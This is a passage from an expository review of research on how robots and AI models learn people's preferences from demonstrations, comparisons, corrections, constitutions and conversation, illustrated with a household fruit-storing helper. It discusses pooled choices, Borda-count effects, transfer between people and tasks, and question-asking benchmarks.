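One student left the physically demanding actions until the end. In the practice task, the last three actions also took more mental effort than the first three, so the program inferred that she wanted to leave mentally demanding work until the end. It then made wrong predictions about the aeroplane, where the two kinds of effort no longer coincided. Another student usually did mentally demanding actions first, but left the propeller hub until last. The researchers suspect that the student was afraid of breaking the propellers while working on the rest of the aeroplane. None of the six features described fragility, and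 nobody had a reason to think about it while working on the practice model.

Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) found in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* that a robot acting on transferred preferences significantly reduced the time people spent waiting, compared with a robot that only reacted to people. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, expected similar findings for cooking and rearranging furniture, according to USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023), but the team had not yet tested this in homes.

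### Following a preference while learning a new task

A helper that has the right rule may still be unable to follow it in a new task. Suppose the woman likes the helper to keep well clear of her glasses. The helper has learned to do this when carrying fruit, and she now wants it to push a heavy bowl across the table. It has to learn the new movement while still keeping the distance she prefers from the glasses.

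In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied transfer with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. The instruction ended with a preference, such as "grasp low". They tested five pairs of preferences in simulation: gripping an object low or high, releasing it low or high, passing close to an obstacle or far from it, gripping from the side or the top, and placing an object in the centre or a corner.

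*Learning Tacit Human Preferences from Demonstrations by Inducing Rules* uses a two-stage method. The model first trains on tasks whose demonstrations are labelled with human preferences, learning both to follow a stated preference and to recognise which one a demonstration shows. For a new task, it gets 100 unlabelled demonstrations. A frozen copy of the model labels them, and another copy learns the new task from the labelled demonstrations.

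The frozen copy labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. After training on these labels, the robot followed the requested preference in 83.8% of simulated trials and completed the task in 89.2%. A robot trained on the new task without labels completed it about as often (88.0%) but followed the preference in only 59.4% of trials.

The researchers examined two of the pairs more closely, starting from the same model each time. Each cell lists the placement result first and the grip height result second.

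| Training on the new task | Completed the task | Followed the preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 85% | 80%, 88% |
| Demonstrations without labels | 69%, 95% | 52%, 50% |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 66%, 92% | 50%, 55% |
| Demonstrations with the model's own labels | 86%, 95% | 83%, 90% |
| Demonstrations with correct labels | 84%, 98% | 98%, 96% |

The preference had already carried over to the new task before the robot trained on it, but ordinary training then erased it. Half of the unlabelled demonstrations showed a low grip and half a high one, all with the same instruction, so the robot could not connect the movements with the words. A household robot that keeps learning new chores could lose its owner's preferences in the same way, even if the written rules stayed the same.

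The method also worked on a real robot arm, where switching tasks was a bigger change than switching rooms. Preferences for staying near or far from an obstacle carried over from lifting objects to pushing a bowl, and preferences for direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested preference in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after training without labels.

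Here the user picks the preference each time, so the robot has learned what "far" looks like in a new task but not whether this person wants it. A rule such as "keep far from glass" could supply the preference, so the two methods would work well together. Both would still depend on a vocabulary that somebody chose in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, and their new demonstrations also had to include both versions of each behaviour. If the woman wants the bowl moved slowly so that the fruit doesn't bruise, the robot has no label for speed and would have to classify her demonstration as "near" or "far".

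## One demonstrator, and transfer to other people

The woman's husband comes home with a bag of apples, and the helper has to decide whether the skin rule applies to him too. The task requires some of what the woman does, such as opening the fridge door to put melon inside. She may share other habits with a group. Perhaps everyone in her village washes fruit because the local farm sells it muddy. And some habits are her own, such as liking to see apples on the table. The helper can't use her examples to tell these three kinds of behaviour apart, because she is the only person in them, just as the neighbour's fruit was always in his own kitchen.

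Examples from several people can partly separate a person's preferences from what the task requires. In *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners*, Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to load a simulated dishwasher from demonstrations of different preferences. The demonstrators always pulled out a rack before putting dishes in it, because the task requires it. They differed in which rack they loaded first and how they treated seven kinds of dish, which allowed 2 × 7! = 10,080 preferences. The researchers trained the network on seven of these, with 80 demonstrations each, and then showed it a single demonstration of a preference that wasn't in the training data.

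The researchers compared the number of dishes the network put in each rack with the number in an expert's demonstration. A perfect match scored 1, and following the wrong preference scored 0. The network averaged 0.62 on familiar preferences and 0.54 on new ones, so most of what it had learned from the earlier demonstrators still helped with a new one. Changing the number of dishes lowered the score to 0.34. But these demonstrators were computer scripts, and the researchers had to label every training demonstration with its preference. If all seven preferences had shared a habit, the network could not have distinguished it from a requirement of the task.

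### Separate autopilots for separate pilots

An early study of rules induced from skilled behaviour did not combine demonstrations from different people. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded three people flying a simulated aircraft, 30 flights each. All three followed the same plan: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, make two turns, line up with the runway and land. The researchers divided each flight into seven stages. For each stage, a program induced four decision trees from the recordings, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. The trees then flew the plane as an autopilot.

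Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, explain that the researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data because people can fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may keep the plane level by adjusting the throttle, since a faster plane gets more lift, while another may do it by repeatedly tilting the nose up and down with the elevators. If their data were combined, the same instrument readings would be paired with different actions. Each control also had its own tree, so an autopilot trained on both pilots could copy one pilot's throttle and the other's elevators, correcting the same error twice.

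A rule learned from one demonstrator can be good enough for the task without describing how anyone else does it. One pilot's take-off rule was to pull back hard on the stick once the plane was moving, until the nose reached a set angle. Every pilot has to raise the nose to take off, but the hard pull and the exact angle may have been this pilot's habits, and 30 flights by the same person can't show whether they were. Simplifying the trees removed the pilots' inconsistent actions, so the autopilots flew very smoothly, but it didn't remove their regular habits.

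Bain and Sammut later called such autopilots brittle and hard to understand, and recommended learning a pilot's goals separately from the actions that achieve them. Isaac and Sammut did this in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, and reused what they had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. This separation might also help with transfer between people, since two pilots can share the goal of level flight and differ only in how they maintain it.

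### One user's constitution on another's choices

Researchers can test whether a rule transfers by using it to predict another person's choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a similar test for numerical scores. It predicts a user's held-out choices with three separate models: one fitted to that user, one fitted to another user picked at random, and one fitted to everyone. If the user's own model does no better than the random user's, fitting a model to each person has no benefit.

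Findeis and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two Chatbot Arena users, and constitutions for two groups of PRISM participants born in different parts of the world. GPT-4o then predicted everyone's choices with no constitution, with their own, and with the other user's or group's.

| Whose choices | No constitution | Own constitution | The other's constitution |
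|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 choices) | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User B (9 choices) | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| Group A (30 choices) | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 choices) | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

Another person's rules never predicted anyone's choices better than no rules did. For the two users, though, the difference was about one choice each. Findeis and colleagues had picked these users because their preferences differed, and they tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it. The test shows that one person's rules can fail to predict another's choices, but not how often this would happen with two people picked at random.

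The group results look stronger. Group A's constitution predicted only 37.9% of group B's choices correctly, which is worse than chance. Group A's rules favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detail. But much of this contrast could come from how the researchers selected the choices. Earlier work had found that group A ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, so the researchers used only pairs in which someone from group A had chosen Mistral's answer. Because there were no examples of group A rejecting Mistral, the constitution may describe how Mistral writes as much as what the group likes.

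Newer studies also suggest that preferences learned from some people may not transfer to others, but the evidence is inconclusive. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) adapted language models to the feedback of simulated people, then had pairs of these people judge each other's models. In all six pairs, each preferred its own. But the simulated people were designed to have distinct tastes, and the only human check used one of the researchers. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) used knowledge from one collection of grading checklists to write checklists for medical questions. These overlapped little with what medical experts had written, scoring about 17% to 19% on a measure that penalizes both missing and superfluous criteria. The earlier collection covered general tasks, so the low score could be due to the change of experts or the change of subject.

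### Pooled choices

A designer can pool the choices of many demonstrators instead of relying on one. Suppose the helper watches ten people each put away the same number of bags of fruit. Six always use the fridge and four always use a bowl. The best single rule for everyone is "fruit goes in the fridge", which predicts 60% of the choices. A separate rule for each person could predict them all.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices predicts that each person will use the fridge 60% of the time, but none of the ten behaves like that. If they all did, the pooled record would look the same, but rules for each person would be no more accurate than the single rule. The helper can distinguish these two cases only if it records who made each choice and sees the same people several times. Such disagreement between people may also have limited the accuracy of the constitutions that Clifford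 and colleagues tested, since PRISM alone has 1,396 participants.

Pooling can also make a minority's preference look like a mistake. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models described who might prefer each of two chatbot answers, one that an annotator had chosen and one that the annotator had rejected. GPT-4o judged the descriptions for rejected answers to be nearly as accurate as those for chosen ones. Many rejected answers would therefore probably suit some users, but a model trained on the pooled choices learns only that annotators rejected them.

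### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out in *Distributional Preference Learning* what a model learns from pooled choices. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". This can include who is choosing, their mood, or the day of the week. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

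With only two options, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but adding a third option can change the result. Suppose the ten people could also keep fruit in a cupboard. The six who like the fridge best rank the bowl second and the cupboard last, while the four who like the bowl best rank the cupboard second and the fridge last.

| Option | Wins against fridge | Wins against bowl | Wins against cupboard | Average |
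|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bowl | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Cupboard | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The bowl now comes first, although six of the ten people prefer the fridge to everything else. The bowl might be a fair compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But the fridge lost its lead only because the helper asked about a cupboard that nobody likes best.

This also gives people a reason to lie. If three of the fridge-lovers claim to prefer the cupboard to the bowl, the bowl's average falls to 55% and the fridge wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who supply training data for chatbots have the same incentive.

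The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for students from poor families. Suppose that 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit each from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

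If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the model usually ranks the options by average benefit. But no method can always do this from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how strong the preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme ones decide for everyone.

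Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each option, where a wide range suggests hidden context. They tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful, without telling the model which kind each comparison was. When they trained one version of the method on each kind separately, the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they trained it on both kinds together, this fell to 53%.

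The ranges also helped with safety. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. For the helper, a wide range of scores for the bowl would suggest that one rule may not suit everyone. But it wouldn't show whether people disagree or each person wavers, or which people want the bowl.

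### Groups and personal exceptions

The helper could sort people into a fridge group and a bowl group and learn a rule for each. It could then assign a new person to a group after seeing them put away one or two bags of fruit. This works if people who share one habit tend to share others. Otherwise, the number of groups grows quickly. Ten unrelated yes/no habits would produce 1,024 groups, each with so few demonstrators that the helper would nearly be learning about one person at a time.

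Sorting people by background is easier, because the helper can do it before those people make any choices, but it is less reliable. Findeis and colleagues' constitution for group B was wrong on 39% of the very choices it was derived from. They also warn that several explanations may fit a group's choices equally well, so someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

Another remedy is to keep shared rules and add each person's exceptions. The helper could wash everyone's apples but put the husband's in the fridge. The equivalent with numerical scores is to learn a set of basic qualities from many people, then estimate how much each quality matters to a new person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) did this for chatbot answers. The researchers learned the qualities from synthetic data, then estimated weights for 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. In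 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred answers adapted to them over GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time, plus or minus about ten points.

Fifteen choices is few enough to be practical. But the volunteers never compared their own adapted answers with answers adapted to someone else, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that everybody would like. It is also hard to tell an exception from a slip with so few choices. If the husband puts one apple in the fridge, he may like cold apples or may have been clearing the table.

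Methods that learn written rules also have to separate a person's taste from qualities that everyone values. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao et al., 2026) trains a language model to write a checklist of rules for each user from texts the user has written. The method drops any rule that too few of the user's earlier texts satisfy. It then compares another text by the user with imitations by models adapted to the user, and rewards the checklist if the real text satisfies more of its rules than the imitations do. A rule such as "write clearly" adds little to the reward, because the imitations are also clear.

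However, all the imitations came from language models, so a rule could earn a reward by describing how human writing in general differs from machine writing. Comparing each user's texts with those of other users would be a stricter test of whether a rule is specific to that user. Qiu and colleagues report that the trained model also worked for new users, but it wrote new rules for each of them, so only its skill at finding rules had to transfer from one person to another.

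### Averages of several judges

When there is a right answer, averaging several people's judgements helps reduce error. Suppose each of the neighbour's friends guesses how sweet a peach is and is typically off by 2 points. If their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is typically off by 2 / √10, or about 0.6 points. Errors they share, such as always overrating red peaches, remain in the average.

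Preferences are different, because two people can disagree without either being wrong. If six people like their peaches at 4 °C and four like them at 20 °C, the average is 10.4 °C, which suits none of them. A majority vote picks something that somebody wants, but it hides the disagreement. In the AlpacaEval data, four people judged each pair of answers. Findeis and colleagues treated the majority's choice as correct and broke ties at random, so when the judges split two against two, none of the rules could have predicted the recorded winner.

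Many judgements combine error and preference. The ethicists whose verdicts went into GenEth may have disagreed because one of them overlooked something, or because they value patients' autonomy differently. Asking each of them the same questions again would help tell which, since people are less likely to repeat a mistake than an answer they believe in. If they each give the same answers again and still disagree, averaging those answers would hide a real difference between them.

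### When one demonstrator is enough

A helper that serves only the woman can learn from her alone. Whether she washes apples because the farm is muddy or because she likes them shiny doesn't affect what the helper should do, unless she moves to another village. One demonstrator can also be enough when people care only about the result. Passengers don't mind whose throttle habits an autopilot has as long as it lands safely, and expert tutors' guidance can help a novice tutor who would never have taught that way.

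One demonstrator is not enough for a rule meant for everyone, and a few who agree may not be enough either. If a share q of people have a different habit, the chance that none of n demonstrators picked at random has it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 40% of people keep fruit in a bowl and the rest use the fridge, there is about a 22% chance that three demonstrators will all use the fridge. If only 10% use a bowl, it takes 22 demonstrators to have a 90% chance of including at least one who does. The chance of missing these people is higher when the demonstrators come from the same household or profession, because they are more likely to share habits that other people don't have.

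A larger sample shows how many people want the fridge and how many want the bowl, but not where to put the fruit they share. A majority vote would choose the fridge, while the Borda count might choose the bowl. Somebody has to decide what would be fair to the people who lose. At home, the helper can often avoid the problem by keeping track of who bought the apples.

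## Demonstrations as the only kind of evidence

Even when the helper knows whose apples it is putting away, there may be preferences it can't learn by watching their owner, however long it watches. Suppose it records everything the woman does with fruit for a year, but she eats her fruit promptly and none of it goes mouldy. The record won't show whether she would throw out one mouldy pear or empty the whole bowl. A second year of watching probably wouldn't help, because her habits prevent the situation. But the helper may face it soon after taking over, if it forgets a pear.

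The record also leaves out the options she rejected, and it may not show which options she had. She may have put some apricots in the fridge because the bowl was in the dishwasher.

In a demonstration, limits of skill or circumstance can look like preferences. Someone who keeps dried fruit on the lowest shelf may like it there or may be unable to reach the others. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a person who guides a robot arm across a table but can't reach the far side. All her demonstrations stop short of where she wants the arm to go, so repeating them only strengthens the wrong conclusion that she wants it to stop there. But she could watch the robot make two movements, one of which reaches the far side, and say which is better.

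Demonstrations may also show only one value of a quantity, which isn't enough to locate a threshold. The woman's fruit bowl stands a metre from the radiator all year. She may want it at least half a metre away, or at least 90 centimetres, or she may not care about the radiator. If she once moved the bowl from 40 centimetres to 60, the helper would have some evidence that 40 is too close and 60 is acceptable.

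### Showing and doing

People can fill some of these gaps if they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of a cook who wants a beginner to learn that raw chicken contaminates other food. She may wash her hands more thoroughly than usual and make sure the beginner sees it.

Ho and colleagues assume that a person who is showing picks the demonstration most likely to lead an observer to the right conclusion. If P(R | j) is the probability that an observer infers the correct reward function R from demonstration j, then

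probability of showing j = P(R | j)^α / (sum of P(R | j′)^α over all possible demonstrations j′)

where a higher α means a more careful teacher. Suppose the woman wants to teach the skin rule, and the helper is also considering the citrus rule. Putting an apple in the bowl fits both rules, so the helper would give the skin rule a probability of 50%. Putting a whole kiwi in the fridge fits only the skin rule, which raises this to 100%. If these are her only two choices, she uses the kiwi 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67% of the time when α is 1, and 89% of the time when α is 3. If she isn't teaching, she just puts away whatever she bought.

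Ho and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner who saw their route could find the goal. One goal was up and to the right. Going up first was more informative, because going right first could also lead to a goal at the lower right. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants whose bonus depended on a partner took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those paid just to reach the goal.

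In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours and lost points for stepping on dangerous colours. Those who were doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and some walked in loops between them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the values of the tiles more accurately from these detours than from the efficient routes, even though it assumes that people are only doing the task.

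This is encouraging, but the detours could mislead a learner about other things. If the woman holds up an apple and turns it around to show the helper its skin, the helper may take this literally and learn to turn every apple. A helper that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching could make the opposite error and look for meaning in every pause. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a demonstration can communicate something extra only if both sides understand that it is meant to. Learning systems differ in whether they get teaching or ordinary behaviour. TidyBot's user types in examples to teach the robot, while CIPHER's user edits a draft because she wants a better email.

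### Every kind of feedback as a choice

The woman can also teach the helper by correcting it, stopping it, answering a question or giving an instruction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as choices from a set of options. Sometimes she sees the options, as when the helper shows her two photographs, but in other cases the helper has to guess what they were. The middle column of the table follows the paper's account.

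| Evidence | What the woman chose from | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: she puts apricots in the fridge | everything she could have done with them | which options she really had |
| Comparison: she picks one of two photographs | the two photographs | anything the photographs have in common |
| Correction: she moves apricots the helper has put away | the changes she could have made | whether she likes the parts she left alone |
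| Stopping the helper | stopping it or letting it carry on | what it should have done instead |
| Instruction: "not in the fridge" | the things she could have said | what exactly she means by the words |
| The state of the kitchen: a full fruit bowl | the states she could have left it in | who filled it, and when |

Some of these choices aren't themselves courses of action, so the learner first translates each option into one. Stopping the helper, for example, becomes everything it had done so far followed by standing still. The learner then assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, so that better options are more probable. If r is a possible set of scores, its new probability after a choice c is

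P(r | c) ∝ P(r) × exp(β r(c)) / (sum of exp(β r(o)) over every option o)

where P(r) is its probability beforehand and β is again higher for more reliable choices. Suppose the helper is considering two explanations of the woman's taste in apricots, and thinks them equally likely.

| Explanation | Fridge | Bowl | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes apricots cold | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| She likes them in the bowl | 1 | 2 | 0 |

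She puts the apricots in the fridge. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.787 under the first explanation and e / (e + e² + 1) = 0.245 under the second. The probability that she likes apricots cold rises from 50% to 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.245), or 76%.

But if the bowl was in the dishwasher, she had only the fridge and the cupboard to choose from. Her choice then has a probability of 0.881 under one explanation and 0.731 under the other, so the probability that she likes apricots cold should have risen only to 55%. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may infer the wrong rewards if it guesses the options wrongly.

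The same formula can combine different kinds of evidence if each choice depends only on her scores and not on her other choices. The next day, the helper puts some apricots in the fridge and the woman moves them to the bowl. She could have left them there, so the first explanation gives the correction a probability of 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119, and the second gives it e² / (e² + e) = 0.731. The probability that she likes apricots cold falls from 76% to 34%. If the helper had known about the dishwasher, it would have fallen from 55% to 16%, so the correction helps a lot but doesn't fully undo the earlier mistake about her options.

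Different kinds of evidence are useful at different times. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal, her answer can show that she dislikes the robot crossing the rug, but not that she cares about the goal. A demonstration can show both, because she could have chosen a route that ended somewhere else. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative evidence at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more informative later. They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. If a person switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably wants it to stop altogether.

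### More evidence with the wrong vocabulary

Mehta and Losey built a system for robot arms that learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together. It makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstrated path, then trains a neural network to score the original above the copies. It treats corrections in much the same way, and also learns to score the corrected movement above the robot's first attempt. When a person compares two paths, the system learns only that the chosen one is better, since both may be poor.

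In tests of the system, simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, either close to the table or without passing over a laptop. Each person gave six pieces of feedback. Two of each of the three kinds worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds, and about as well as a method that was given the relevant features in advance.

In a study with 15 real participants, the system did better than two of three competing methods on all three tasks, and better than the third on one. This study is less informative about the kinds of evidence, because the competing methods also learned in different ways. Two of these methods let participants correct the robot, but participants chose to keep giving full demonstrations because its early attempts were so poor.

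Mehta and Losey also tested the effect of leaving a relevant feature out of a learner's list. They simulated 500 people who cared to different degrees about the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. When all three features were on its list, DemPref, an existing method that learns weights for a fixed list of features, did better than Mehta and Losey's system. When one feature was removed, DemPref got worse as it received more comparisons, because it treated the answers as information about the two remaining features.

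Suppose the woman chooses peaches only by how bruised they are, while the helper records only their size and colour. It shows her ten pairs of peaches and asks her to choose one from each. In seven pairs the less bruised peach happens to be the larger one, so the helper concludes that she likes large peaches. Before asking, it had no reason to favour large peaches, but now it will choose a large, bruised peach over a small, perfect one. Ten more questions could make it more confident without giving it any information about bruises.

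The same thing happened with corrections. Coactive, a method whose only feature was distance to the goal, treated every correction as being about that distance. Mehta and Losey's system did better when features were missing, because its network didn't rely on a list of features. But a network can learn only from what its sensors record, and the woman can't read its weights. If the helper is to keep readable rules, more evidence of the same kinds won't add a missing concept, so somebody or something has to supply it.

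### Words for concepts and demonstrations for quantities

*SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues, 2025) gets the concepts from the user. It learns what someone considers a good place for a robot to pull over, for a taxi to drop off a passenger, or for a car to park. The user drives a robot to a suitable place with a joystick and explains the choice, for example as being on the pavement and far from any people or cars.

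A language model picks out the concepts in the explanation. A vision model can usually find objects such as cars without help, but people differ about what counts as "far", so SYNAPSE asks the user to explain any such word that is new to it. The language model then writes a program with gaps where the numbers should be, and a solver searches for the numbers that make the program fit as many of the demonstrations as possible.

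Suppose the woman tells a driverless taxi that she likes to get out close to a door. The program has the form "good if the distance to the door is at most T", where T is the gap. She shows the taxi good places 4 and 9 metres from a door, and rejects places at 15 and 16 metres. Any T from 9 up to just under 15 fits. If she later accepts a place at 18 metres because it is raining, no value of T fits all five examples. The solver would still choose a T between 9 and 15, because that gets four examples right, while a T of 18 gets only three. The taxi learned from her words that distance to a door matters, which it might not have found from a few recordings. It then used her choices to set T, a number she might have found hard to state.

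Modak and colleagues tested SYNAPSE on photographs of a university campus in which someone had marked the suitable places. The table gives the average overlap between the marked areas and each method's predictions. For pulling over, SYNAPSE learned from 29 demonstrations, while the competing neural networks were trained on 224 labelled images.

| Task | SYNAPSE, familiar area | Best other method, familiar area | SYNAPSE, new area | Best other method, new area |
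|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling over | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.1% | 63.7% |
| Dropping off | 80.2% | 72.2% | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Parking | 66.9% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 52.8% |

SYNAPSE's lead was larger in the new area for all three tasks. This suggests that its rules depended less on how the first area looked, although its users had also given it explanations that the neural networks didn't get.

Asking about the user's words raised SYNAPSE's score on the full set of photographs for pulling over from 64.1% to 76.1%. An image-recognition network trained on only 29 examples scored 65.7%, so SYNAPSE had no advantage over it without the questions.

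In another test, ten people each arranged objects on a dinner table for five tasks and explained their choices. They then rated SYNAPSE's arrangements for these tasks and three new ones. The ratings averaged about 7.0 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the best competing method. Each person's program also produced the arrangements that suited that person best, so the programs captured some individual differences.

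SYNAPSE still depends on people being able to name what matters to them. If the woman chooses places by how well lit they are but talks about doors, the solver can only fit a distance to doors, much as DemPref misread answers about its missing feature. Modak and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, note that SYNAPSE gives old and new demonstrations equal weight, so it can't adapt when someone's preferences change.

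*Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game to compare explaining with demonstrating. Explaining suffered more when teacher and learner perceived different things, but demonstrating was less likely to convey fine distinctions. If the woman judges ripeness by smell and the helper has only a camera, showing it which peaches she means may be more useful than telling it to chill "ripe" fruit.

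### Finding preferences through conversation

A user may not think to mention a preference unless asked the right question. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tested whether language models ask such questions. In one task, a simulated user wanted advice, for example about restaurants or shopping, and had one to three unstated preferences. The model could ask up to ten questions, and after each answer it wrote a full reply to the original request. It succeeded if a reply satisfied all the unstated preferences. Other tasks involved summarizing texts and playing Twenty Questions.

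The researchers report success rates of 32% to 98%, but they also report rates as low as 20% for shopping advice with three hidden preferences. The models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions with the same number of preferences.

The order of the questions mattered. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, first asked about regions, local dishes and festivals, and only its fifth question uncovered the user's aversion to spicy food. But many failures came after a question had uncovered a preference. The most common errors were neglecting a stated preference or following it only partly.

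In a variant of the summary task, the user saw a draft each time and could comment on it instead of answering the question. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. Commenting on a draft is a kind of correction, so this also supports combining questions with other feedback.

All four models were small or are now old, so current models may ask better questions. More importantly, GPT-4o played the users, who had their preferences in writing and answered truthfully. Their preferences were unstated but not tacit in Polanyi's sense, so the benchmark can't show whether questions would help someone who doesn't know what guides her choices.

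### Unreliable answers

One objection to asking people about their preferences is that it brings back the self-reports that demonstrations were supposed to replace. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have misled a helper who asked whether an item's position affected their choices, and people's corrections in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film study didn't reliably improve predictions. A question can also lead someone to make up a preference she didn't have.

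How serious this is depends on what the helper asks. Michie's experts and Morris and colleagues' participants did fairly well when the questions were about familiar features. SYNAPSE gets roughly this kind of information from the user and infers the quantities from the demonstrations. A comparison requires even less self-knowledge, because the woman only has to say which of two bowls of fruit she would rather have. Asking "Why did you put the apricots in the fridge?" is riskier, because it invites the sort of plausible explanation that Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

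In Jeon and colleagues' framework, each kind of feedback can have its own β. The helper could give the woman's explanations a low β if they often fail to match what she does, and a β of zero would make it ignore them. Lowering β handles careless answers better than consistent errors. If a shopper always denies that position matters, each denial will still push the helper slightly in the wrong direction unless β is zero.

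It is safer to treat a person's answer as a candidate rule and test it against their choices. CLIPR, which outperformed TidyBot with simulated users because it asked questions, does this when it revises its rules. If the woman says she puts apricots in the fridge because they are soft, the helper can check where she put other soft fruit. If it has no record of any, it can buy soft pears and see where she puts them.

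Arranging a situation this way can also uncover a reason that neither watching nor asking would reveal. A helper in the stockings study could have found out whether position mattered just by swapping the pairs around.
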